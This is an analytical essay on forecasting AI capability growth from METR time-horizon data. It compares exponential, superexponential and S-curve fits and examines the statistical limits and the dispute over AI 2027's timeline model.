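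Estimates of task length are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite probably rank as the longest partly because METR overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the models that solve them. METR could not rule out that correcting for this would reduce those horizons by anywhere from zero to 60%.

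Errors of this kind tilt the trend because they affect one end more than the other. At a doubling time of 89 days, horizons double 4.1 times in a year. If the newest models' horizons are reduced by 20% and those from a year earlier are unchanged, the doubling time rises to 97 days. A 35% reduction raises it to 105 days. Over three years, the same reductions have less effect, raising a doubling time of 131 days to 136 or 142 days.

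An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor only moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic scale. This is why ErnestScribbler's changes to the human task times hardly affected the doubling time, although they moved the horizons much more. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

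The same distinction helps in judging complaints about the people METR timed. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the sample as very small and biased, and the tasks as contrived. METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need, because the people it timed knew less about each task than someone doing similar work in their own job. If the times are too long by a similar factor on all tasks, the horizons will also be too long, but the doubling time will be about right.

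The doubling time would be wrong if the bias depended on task length. ErnestScribbler could not test one such possibility, that stronger people attempted the harder tasks. Suppose that a standard group would have taken t′ = c × tᵏ, where t is METR's time. Then

log h′ = log c + k × log h

The constant c only shifts the line, but k multiplies its slope. If more skilled people did the longer tasks, METR's times for those tasks are too short and k is greater than one. With k = 1.1, a doubling time of 131 days would become 119 days. If k varied with task length, a straight trend would curve.

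### Measuring models against human reliability

People also fail more often at longer tasks. According to METR's fitted curve for the people it timed, they succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes comparing models with people instead of with a fixed success rate such as 50%. Its human-relative horizon is the task length below which a model is more reliable than the people. For GPT-5 this is about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon of 2.3 hours.

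To calculate it, write a model's log-odds of success as α − β × ln t and the human log-odds as α_h − β_h × ln t. The two lines cross at

ln H = (α − α_h) / (β − β_h)

The model's β measures how quickly its success rate falls with task length. For most models it is larger than the human β. As the two converge, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon H grows without limit, even if the model changes only a little.

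On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The post also compared an exponential with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It used the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, to give the two curves weights that sum to 1. The hyperbola's weight was 0.99 for the human-relative horizon but 0.45 for METR's. The post warns that these results are sensitive to which models it includes, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

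The measure is unstable. The human-relative horizon jumped from 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, for the next model, Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's β was 0.40, very close to the human 0.38. The post does not take the larger number literally, but it does treat the jump as support for a hyperbola. That support is weak because part of the jump came from Opus 4.5 doing slightly worse than earlier models on short tasks, which makes a success curve shallower. The post also used METR's estimates from before the March correction, when the mistaken penalty was making curves too shallow, and even a small error matters when the two slopes are this close.

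The human data are the larger problem. METR has played down these success rates because the people it timed had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If those people had succeeded at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of 35.9 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have one of 39.4 minutes. Changing the human baseline can therefore reverse the order of the models as well as bend the trend. The date at which the fitted hyperbola reaches infinity moved much less, from September to December 2026, but that stability depends on the hyperbola being the right curve.

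### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

A scale could also mislead because the tasks behind it differ from ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons on METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google had published about AI use in their own research. METR had not measured all the relevant models, so Naam used horizons analysts had extrapolated from ECI scores. At 80% success, these horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. The corresponding ratios for the scenario in *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, were 111 and 114.

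The conversion gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam attributes this gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can score, whereas real work is messier.

Naam responds to three objections to the comparison, the first of which is that the ECI may be a poor basis for the conversion. Another weakness is that the 26.7-hour figure is well above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements, so it extrapolates the relation between the two scales into a range with little data to check it.

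Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures. Naam also reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models were speeding up AI progress, but that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

The third objection, that some of the internal tasks were impossible, could account for much of the gap. If 15% of them were, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. On METR's logistic curve, moving from 80% to 94% shortens the horizon by the same factor as moving from 50% to 80%, which is about ten for Claude Opus 4.6. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore turn a roughly threefold gap into a 33-fold one.

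A constant gap, whatever its cause, would not change the doubling time, so Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more for the trend. Naam bases this claim on OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If this slower growth continued, benchmark trends would overstate the pace of progress in real work as well as its level, but the evidence so far covers about four months at one company.

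## Exponential, superexponential and S-shaped curves on the same data

An analyst also has to choose the shape of the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* points out that METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date, so the procedure does not push the points towards an exponential. METR draws an exponential through them, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Other analysts have drawn curves that bend upwards from such a line or level off.

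The formulas are simplest with y = log₂ h, which is the horizon counted in doublings, and with time t in years:

| Shape | Formula for y | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential) | a + bt | constant |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | change by 2c every year |
| Power law | a + bt^p | rise if p is above 1, fall if it is below 1 |
| Hyperbola | a − m × log₂(t* − t) | rise without limit as t approaches t* |
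| Logistic with ceiling L | log₂ L − log₂(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | fall towards zero as h approaches L |

The hyperbola reaches an infinite horizon on the date t*. The logistic curve is steepest at t₀, its inflection point, when the horizon is half of L.

All four curves can approximate the straight line. The quadratic does so when c is zero, the power law when p is 1, the logistic curve when the ceiling is far above the data, and the hyperbola when t* is far in the future and m is large. If the analyst can adjust every constant, none of them will fit the data worse than an exponential. METR reports that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, but that comparison can only rule out a hyperbola more constrained than the one in the table.

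### What would produce each shape

A straight line on a log scale requires inputs that grow by a constant factor each year, with constant returns. If developers multiply training compute by four or five every year, and each increase multiplies the horizon by the same factor, horizons grow exponentially. A quadratic requires the inputs' yearly growth factor to keep rising, for example because investment is accelerating. A power law with p between 1 and 2 also accelerates, but the acceleration shrinks each year. A power law with p below 1 describes diminishing returns.

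A hyperbola needs feedback, such as AI systems doing AI research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines equations in which a system's capability A determines how fast A rises. The standard one is

dA/dt = kA^r

Growth is exponential if r = 1. If r is above 1, A follows a hyperbola and reaches infinity at a finite date. Economic models of research suggest how this could happen. In these models, progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ, which is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. It also depends on A^(1 − β), where β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labour is computing power multiplied by A, which here stands for the systems' efficiency. With constant computing power, this gives

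r = 1 + λ − β

so growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, which makes r 1.2. Each doubling of A then takes 13% less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes four months, all the doublings after it, however many, fit into the following 27 months.

Ord expects something to stop any real process before it reaches infinity. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without having an end date. If dA/dt = A log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so the curve bends upwards on a logarithmic chart but never becomes vertical. Whether growth has an end date depends on how long each round of improvement takes. If every round takes at least a month, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so A stays finite however large each improvement is. Only rounds whose length shrinks towards zero can produce a hyperbola like the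 superexponential curve in *AI 2027*.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains some signs of feedback, although Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to a summary by the commentator Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase. Even if the estimate is right, a single doubling of the rate would only make a straight line steeper, whereas a hyperbola requires the rate to keep rising as the systems improve.

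Human judgement could also limit how short each round of improvement becomes. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November 2026 update, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. As long as research needs people for a step like this, each round must take at least as long as they need to do that step.

An S-curve has an upper limit, which is L in the equation dA/dt = kA − kA²/L. Growth is almost exponential while A is far below L, then slows as the second term grows, until the two terms cancel at A = L. For AI, the limit could come from exhausting the gains from one training method, or from a shortage of chips, electricity or data.

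### Why a short series cannot separate the shapes

The coefficient c in the quadratic is the simplest measure of how much a trend bends. Suppose that n models appear at even intervals over T years, and that each value of y has an independent random error with standard deviation s. Measuring time from the middle of the period, as u = t − T/2, leaves c unchanged. A straight line can account for the average of u² but not for its variation around that average, so only this variation reveals the bend. For evenly spaced points, the average of u² is about T²/12 and the average of u⁴ is about T⁴/80, so the variance of u² is

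T⁴/80 − (T²/12)² = T⁴/180

The standard error of c is s divided by the square root of n times this variance:

SE(c) = s / √(n × T⁴/180) = s × √(180/n) / T²

METR (2026) notes in its March review of modelling assumptions that the 95% interval for a horizon is often a factor of two in both directions, which corresponds to an s of about half a doubling. With 15 models, the standard error of c is then 0.05 if the data span six years and 0.43 if they span two.

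The slope of the quadratic changes by 2cT over the whole period, so in a two-year series one standard error corresponds to a change in slope of about 1.7 doublings a year. To exclude a straight line at the usual 5% level, an analyst would need an estimated change of about twice that, or 3.5 doublings a year. METR's trends from 2019 and from 2024 rise by 1.9 and 4.1 doublings a year, a difference of only 2.2.

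Such bends are hard to see because a straight line can fit most of the curve closely. If the slope of a quadratic rises by a total of 1.7 doublings per year over two years, the best-fitting straight line stays within 0.29 doublings of it during that period. This is a 22% difference in the horizon, well below the typical error of a single measurement. But two years after the data end, the two forecasts differ by a factor of 13.

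Adding models helps much less than adding years. A two-year series would need 1,215 models, 81 times as many, to be as precise as a six-year series of 15. Smaller errors would help more than extra models, and the true s may be below half a doubling because METR's errors are partly shared across models. The drawback of a longer series is that fitting it assumes one smooth curve describes both GPT-2 and today's reasoning models.

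Two years of data also provide little evidence about an end date. For example, a hyperbola could rise by three doublings a year at the midpoint of the period and reach infinity five years after that midpoint. Its bend at the midpoint would correspond to a c of 0.3, which is less than one standard error. An analyst could not tell it from a straight line, even though the horizon would become infinite four years after the newest model.

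A high R² does not rule out a bend. With no noise, a straight line has an R² of 0.99 even if the growth rate doubles smoothly over the period, and 0.94 if growth starts from a standstill and speeds up steadily. If horizons rise by 12 doublings at a constant rate and each measurement has an error of half a doubling, the R² is about 0.98, the figure that Ge and colleagues cite for METR's line. If the growth rate had doubled along the way, the R² would be 0.97.

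Scatter between models released around the same time can lower R² even if the underlying trend is straight, so a low R² does not show that the trend bends. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* fits exponentials to several series, with an R² of 0.98 for training compute, 0.88 for METR's 80% horizons and 0.66 for the number of parameters in frontier models.

### Four curves through METR's task data

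*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a blog post, tests several curve shapes on the results of individual tasks rather than on already calculated horizons. It uses a method from educational testing to estimate each task's difficulty, each model's ability and the trend in ability at the same time. The analysis is Bayesian, which means it starts with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity (the prior) and updates it with the data.

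The post fits four shapes to ability over time: linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating. Linear growth in ability corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, and the linear fit gives a horizon doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The saturating shape is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability. The post scores each shape by estimating how well it predicts an observation left out of the fit. The scores differ by at most about six points, which the post treats as a tie.

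Their forecasts differ far more. The table gives the mean dates at which each curve reaches 50% horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. The post associates the 125-year horizon with AI that can automate coding.

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
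| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |

The quadratic curve reaches the one-month horizon 10 months earlier than the linear one, and the 125-year horizon 31 months earlier. The saturating curve almost never reaches either horizon.

The post also fitted a curve with a finite end date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. With the power law, the data favoured a p above 1 and did not support slower-than-exponential growth. This holds only within the power-law family, because the saturating curve, which does slow down, fitted equally well.

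A commenter from METR objected that the post left out models from before 2024, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best from 2019 onwards. The author then added the older data, which brought the scores even closer together, to within about three points. However, the longer series had a visible kink that a single smooth curve fit poorly.

The table understates the uncertainty because the post treats the human task times as exact. The score used to compare the fits mainly measures how well a curve fills gaps, since an observation left out of the fit usually has others on both sides of it, but the forecasts depend on how the curve continues beyond the data. The post's separate claim that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long is less secure, because METR staff disputed the post's account of their method and a statistician who works with METR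 got longer 80% horizons than METR's from a similar analysis.

### The S-curve with its inflection in June 2025

Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to horizons in minutes, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithms of horizons. In minutes, a five-minute error counts the same for a ten-second horizon as for a two-hour one, although it is a 30-fold error in the first case and a 4% error in the second. Models with very short horizons therefore have almost no influence on the curve. From late 2024 onwards, horizons in minutes rise roughly in a straight line, as the middle of an S-curve does, so the fit places the inflection there.

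On a logarithmic scale, the same curve does not match the older models. The growth rate of a logistic curve is k × (1 − h/L), so it can only fall, and it has halved by the inflection. METR's doubling times have become shorter, which means the growth rate has risen. For example, a logistic curve that passes through GPT-4o's 9 minutes in May 2024 and reaches 100 minutes in June 2025 gives a horizon of 21 seconds for GPT-4 and a fifth of a millisecond for GPT-2. GPT-4's measured horizon was about 4 minutes.

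Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of 5 and 18 minutes. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR's line minimises a different error. They also tried a formula that multiplies two exponentials, which they fitted to the results of individual tasks instead of the horizons. Its error was 2,875, even though it can reproduce METR's single exponential. The errors therefore depend more on what each fit minimised than on which shape is right.

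#### Base ability and reasoning

Their more detailed model separates a language model's base ability from its reasoning:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability both follow S-curves over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, which the paper describes as the second wave of growth.

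Ge and colleagues support their account with a theorem about a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflections. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection and flattens after the last. In between, new technologies can keep growth going as old ones level off, but the growth rate falls as each one matures, as it must for any product of logistic curves. The simplified version in the theorem therefore cannot produce the acceleration in METR's data. The fitted formula can, because it includes reasoning as one plus a rising term, which can add new growth.

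#### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

While the horizon is far below L, a logistic curve is almost exactly

h ≈ L × e^(k(t − t₀))

If an analyst doubles the ceiling L and moves t₀ later by one doubling time, the early part of the curve stays nearly the same. The analyst therefore cannot tell from early data whether growth will stop at ten hours or at a thousand, which is why METR does not fit logistic curves. The only sign of a ceiling is that the horizon h falls below the exponential, by a fraction equal to h/L. At 5% of the ceiling, the horizon is 5% below the exponential, a gap METR could not detect. At half the ceiling, the gap is a full doubling, or about two standard errors of a single measurement.

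The fit to minutes does produce a definite ceiling, between three and four hours, but only because it assumes that the recent rise in minutes is the middle of an S-curve.

#### Horizons measured since

The data in Ge and colleagues' paper ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out the same month, and METR published an estimate of almost five hours for it in December, before the paper appeared in February 2026. The figures below come from METR's larger set of tasks. Cotra gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

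| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% on the new tasks. If the S-curve's ceiling rises by the same proportion, it becomes roughly five to five and a half hours. Opus 4.5 is then close to the ceiling, and the lower limit for Opus 4.6 no longer clearly exceeds it. But the lower limit for Mythos Preview is still well above that ceiling, so the simple S-curve failed within about two months of publication.

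It is less clear how well the model with separate base and reasoning abilities forecast progress. Its forecasts stayed close to METR's exponential until early July 2026, then levelled off. The exponential, which starts from GPT-5 and doubles every 200 days, reaches about seven hours by early July on the old tasks, or about eleven with the same 55% adjustment. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had higher estimates months earlier, so this forecast was probably also too low, although the intervals around those estimates do not exclude it. METR's November update, in which some capabilities were still growing exponentially, came only four months after the two forecasts separated.

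The later conference version of Ge and colleagues' paper has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but still aims only to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. The failed ceiling shows that their S-curve was no more reliable than the exponential they criticised, though it does not refute their argument about fragility.

### Choosing a shape by its mechanism

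Bayes's rule shows why the fit alone often cannot decide between two curves:

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under one curve / probability under the other)

If both curves fit equally well and have similar flexibility, the last factor is close to 1. An analyst who began with three-to-one odds on a straight line over a quadratic will end with about the same odds. The forecast then depends on why the analyst chose those odds.

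*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that people who predict a plateau should explain what will cause it, for example by modelling the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress. For someone who knows nothing about the causes, the post suggests a rule of thumb based on how long the trend has already lasted:

P(the trend lasts at least x more years) = age / (age + x)

The rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 22% chance of ending within two years. This estimate depends on the start date as much as the slope does. If the current trend began with the faster growth of 2024, it was only about two years old when the post appeared in 2026, and the chance is about 50%.

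A causal explanation can be checked even before the curves separate. For example, the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicts depends on the share of computing power used for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. If that share grows large and horizons keep rising as fast as before, the explanation is wrong, whichever curve fits best. Forecasters who expect a finite end date also need a causal explanation. On Ord's analysis, they should be able to show that each round of AI improvement takes less time than the last, and that nothing in training, testing or human review will soon stop the rounds from getting shorter.

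## The dispute over the superexponential curve in AI 2027

The best-known forecast with a finite end date is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). It estimates when a company will first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and AI systems take over AI research during that year.

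AI 2027's simpler model extends METR's 80% time horizons. It starts from 15 minutes, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and calculates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median estimate of the necessary horizon was 1.5 months of working time. Lifland's was 10 years, which allows for differences between METR's tasks and real work.

The first doubling takes 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9. This is a compromise between METR's seven-month trend since 2019, a 3.5-month trend since 2024 and a 2.5-month trend on another coding benchmark. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth from there, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to slower growth. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

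### Why the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months

If the first doubling takes a time d and each later one is shorter by a share r, the first n doublings take

d + d(1 − r) + d(1 − r)² + … + d(1 − r)^(n−1) = d × (1 − (1 − r)^n) / r

As n grows, (1 − r)^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches d/r. With d at 4.5 months and r at 10%, this is 45 months. Any number of doublings fits into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite. After t months it is

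h(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

where the exponent is ln 2 / ln 0.9. This is a hyperbola. The table compares it with a steady doubling time of 4.5 months.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | – | never | 45 months |

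Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months to the exponential forecast but less than eight to the superexponential one. The superexponential forecast depends much more on d and r than on the threshold. The 80% interval for d puts the infinite horizon 25 to 90 months away, and an r of 5% instead of 10% also moves it to 90 months. The original simulation varied d but used an r of 10% in every superexponential run.

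The months in these formulas are months of progress at the 2024 rate. The model also assumes that AI tools increasingly speed up algorithmic research, which shortens the calendar time, so even the "exponential" case bends upwards on a chart of horizons against dates. With Lifland's estimates, the model's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027. Lifland put more weight on a second model, which adds separate delays for skills that METR's tasks do not test. Its median was December 2028.

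### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the superexponential curve had little support. One original reason for the curve was that companies now release models sooner after training them, but titotal showed that this counts against it. If older models waited longer for release, the real gaps between models were longer, and growth was slower, than the chart suggests. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another reason was METR's faster trend since 2024, but a faster exponential or a temporary boost would explain that equally well.

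titotal also objected that the date of the infinite horizon, d/r, does not depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user changed the start of the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, with a median of 2035. The change adds 36 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, they would take more than 13 years, but the superexponential curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold only about 15 months later.

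The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is, not on the date. Halving the starting horizon to 7.5 minutes then makes the first doubling five months long, and the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months instead of 45. This removes the paradox, but the end date still depends on the doubling time at one particular horizon, for which the authors gave an interval of 2.5 to 9 months.

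#### Differences between the text, the code and the graph

When titotal ran the formula for AI speedups backwards, the formula implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The 66% figure came from a bug in how the code interpolated between speedups. On Lifland's estimates, the speedup rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 with a superhuman coder. The code set the halfway speedup to √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87.

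The description of the second model included an S-curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal at first wrote that the description left these dates out, then withdrew the charge because a table listed them. Lifland and Jurkovic had also set the ceiling of the S-curve by hand at around 2.0, above the score of 1.5 that the model needed. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data too, the ceiling came out close to the scores AI had already reached, so the curve never reached 1.5.

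The *AI 2027* website also showed a curve through METR's data that came from neither model. Its caption gave an r of 15%, not 10%. The graph omitted GPT-2 and GPT-3 and placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Members of the team nevertheless cited new METR results near this curve as weak evidence for their forecast. The authors later found that the code had applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm instead of the horizon itself, which made the curve rise too fast in 2025. They accepted that they should have shown a trajectory from the model or labelled the graph more clearly. They pointed out that the model's trajectory was lower in 2025, so comparing the new results with it would have made their forecast look better.

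#### Six stories for the same data

titotal then drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points. The table shows when each reaches the two thresholds for a superhuman coder.

| Curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, r = 20% | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential with AI speedups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
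| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradually accelerating, with no end date | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The point was that *AI 2027* had picked one narrow possibility and needed evidence for it beyond the fit, which is the same difficulty that later analyses of METR's tasks ran into. The authors agreed with this part of the critique. They disagreed that the other evidence was missing.

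### The case for superexponential growth

Their main argument starts from the fact that METR measures tasks in human working time. An AI much better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon on this scale. If such an AI is possible after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, because an exponential never reaches infinity. Kwa and colleagues had made the same argument in METR's original paper.

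titotal found infinite horizons unreasonable, because a task of infinite length is one that a person could finish only with infinite time. The authors replied that the term means something weaker, namely that the AI's success rate stays above 80% however long the task is.

A more serious problem is that METR measures an AI's absolute success rate, not whether it outperforms people. Under METR's formula, an AI whose success rate falls as tasks get longer has a finite horizon, even if it outperforms people at every task length. The original forecast conceded that, for this reason, horizons might never become infinite.

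The authors' later reply uses a thought experiment about coders who work 100 times as fast as normal. In the time one person needs for a task, such a coder could make 100 attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

The horizon would therefore be infinite as long as the chance of success on a single attempt never fell below about 1.6%. This requires the attempts to fail independently and the coder to recognise which one worked. Both are doubtful for a project that takes years, where the same mistaken assumption could spoil every attempt. The authors think an infinite horizon is likely but do not rule out a finite one.

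They also argue that longer tasks may need fewer new skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take better planning, division of work and correction of mistakes, which carry over between long tasks. Each doubling could therefore need less progress than the last.

titotal expects the opposite for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. Human careers also count against the argument. A junior developer who can finish tasks lasting several weeks usually cannot lead a project with a million lines of code.

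METR's tasks so far provide no evidence that doublings get easier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that doublings become harder after the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, with no sign that they become easier again among the longest tasks. But Lifland expects doublings to get substantially easier only at horizons of weeks to months, and the METR tasks in the paper stop at about 30 hours.

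Lifland also estimated the difficulty of doublings at various horizons without looking at what the estimates implied for the model. Compared with those estimates, the 10% formula accelerated too much at short horizons relative to long ones. The authors kept the formula because they found no better one that was as simple, but they lowered their median for r to 8% in a new model.

titotal saw no justification for giving the superexponential curve a probability of about 40%. The authors stood by a substantial weight, and by December 2025 they thought that Lifland's original 45% had been too low.

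After the authors fixed the speedup bug, their superexponential curve matched past horizons much better, which they attributed largely to luck. The match is weak evidence for the curve, because a steady doubling time of seven months also comes close. Starting from 15 minutes in February 2025 and leaving out AI speedups, the 10% curve gives about 4 seconds for GPT-3 in May 2020, and the steady seven-month doubling time gives about 3 seconds. The measured 80% horizon was 2 seconds. Only a steady doubling time of 4.5 months fits badly, giving about a seventh of a second.

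### How far the forecast moved

Lifland had already revised the simpler model in May 2025, following suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson, and its median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. Lifland attributes 13 months of the shift to a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research. Making superexponential growth more likely to start at longer horizons added five months, and letting r vary added only one.

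The bug that titotal found changed the forecast by about nine months on its own. Together, the corrections and improvements from titotal and Johnson moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The authors paid each critic $500 and added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

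The AI Futures Project then replaced the whole model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the median for full coding automation three to five years later than the April 2025 forecast did, mainly because it treats the automation of AI research differently. The shape of the curve was therefore a small part of the revision, and the authors had become more confident in superexponential growth even as their forecasts moved later. In 2026 they gave time horizons less weight, partly because disagreement over the curve's shape could change the result so much.

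### The curve against later horizons

GPT-5 provided an early test in August 2025. When tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, the commenter β-redex called this strong evidence against the superexponential model, because the curve on the website reached four hours by the end of 2025 and an eightfold improvement in under five months seemed implausible. ryan_greenblatt had thought that scaled-up training might bring a 50% horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's 50% horizon was much shorter, and he concluded that there had been no very large jumps in progress in 2025.

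The table compares later 80% horizons with three curves, all of which start from 15 minutes in February 2025 and leave out AI speedups. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is approximate. The figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, three hours and six minutes, comes from Blockchain News, which says it matched expert forecasters' median prediction for the end of 2026.

| Model or date | Measured | Exponential, 7 months | Exponential, 4.5 months | Superexponential, 4.5 months and 10% |
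|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 25 minutes | 26 minutes | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 1.2 hours | 0.8 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 3.1 hours | 0.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| End of 2026 | – | 2.3 hours | 7.6 hours | 22 hours |

GPT-5 was almost exactly on the seven-month trend. But the other two curves both predicted 35 minutes, so the result was not evidence against the superexponential shape in particular. It was at most weak evidence against a fast start, since METR's interval ran from 8 to 65 minutes.

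The 2026 models were well above the seven-month trend. Opus 4.6 was below both faster curves in February, and Mythos Preview was above both a month or two later, so the noise is larger than the difference between the two curves. Part of the gain comes from METR's change of tasks in January 2026. If the change raised Mythos Preview's 80% horizon by 55%, as METR found for GPT-5's 50% horizon, then Mythos Preview's horizon on the old tasks would be two hours, between the two faster curves.

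The curve on the *AI 2027* website did much worse. Even Mythos Preview, in March 2026, had a horizon below the four hours that the curve had reached three months earlier. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that 80% horizons had advanced at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. β-redex was therefore right about the published curve, but the forecast behind it was still on track. The model run predicts a horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026, far above the 22 hours in the table, partly because the run includes AI speedups.

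By the end of 2026, the two faster curves differ by a factor of three, which is more than the typical error of a horizon. But a horizon of 22 hours is close to the limit of the tasks METR used for these measurements. Kinniment and colleagues warned in November 2026 that the relevant capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Naam used ECI scores to derive a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, well above the two curves, which give about four and eight hours. If that extrapolation is right, horizons have grown even faster than the 10% curve.

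### Acceleration in the past and in the future

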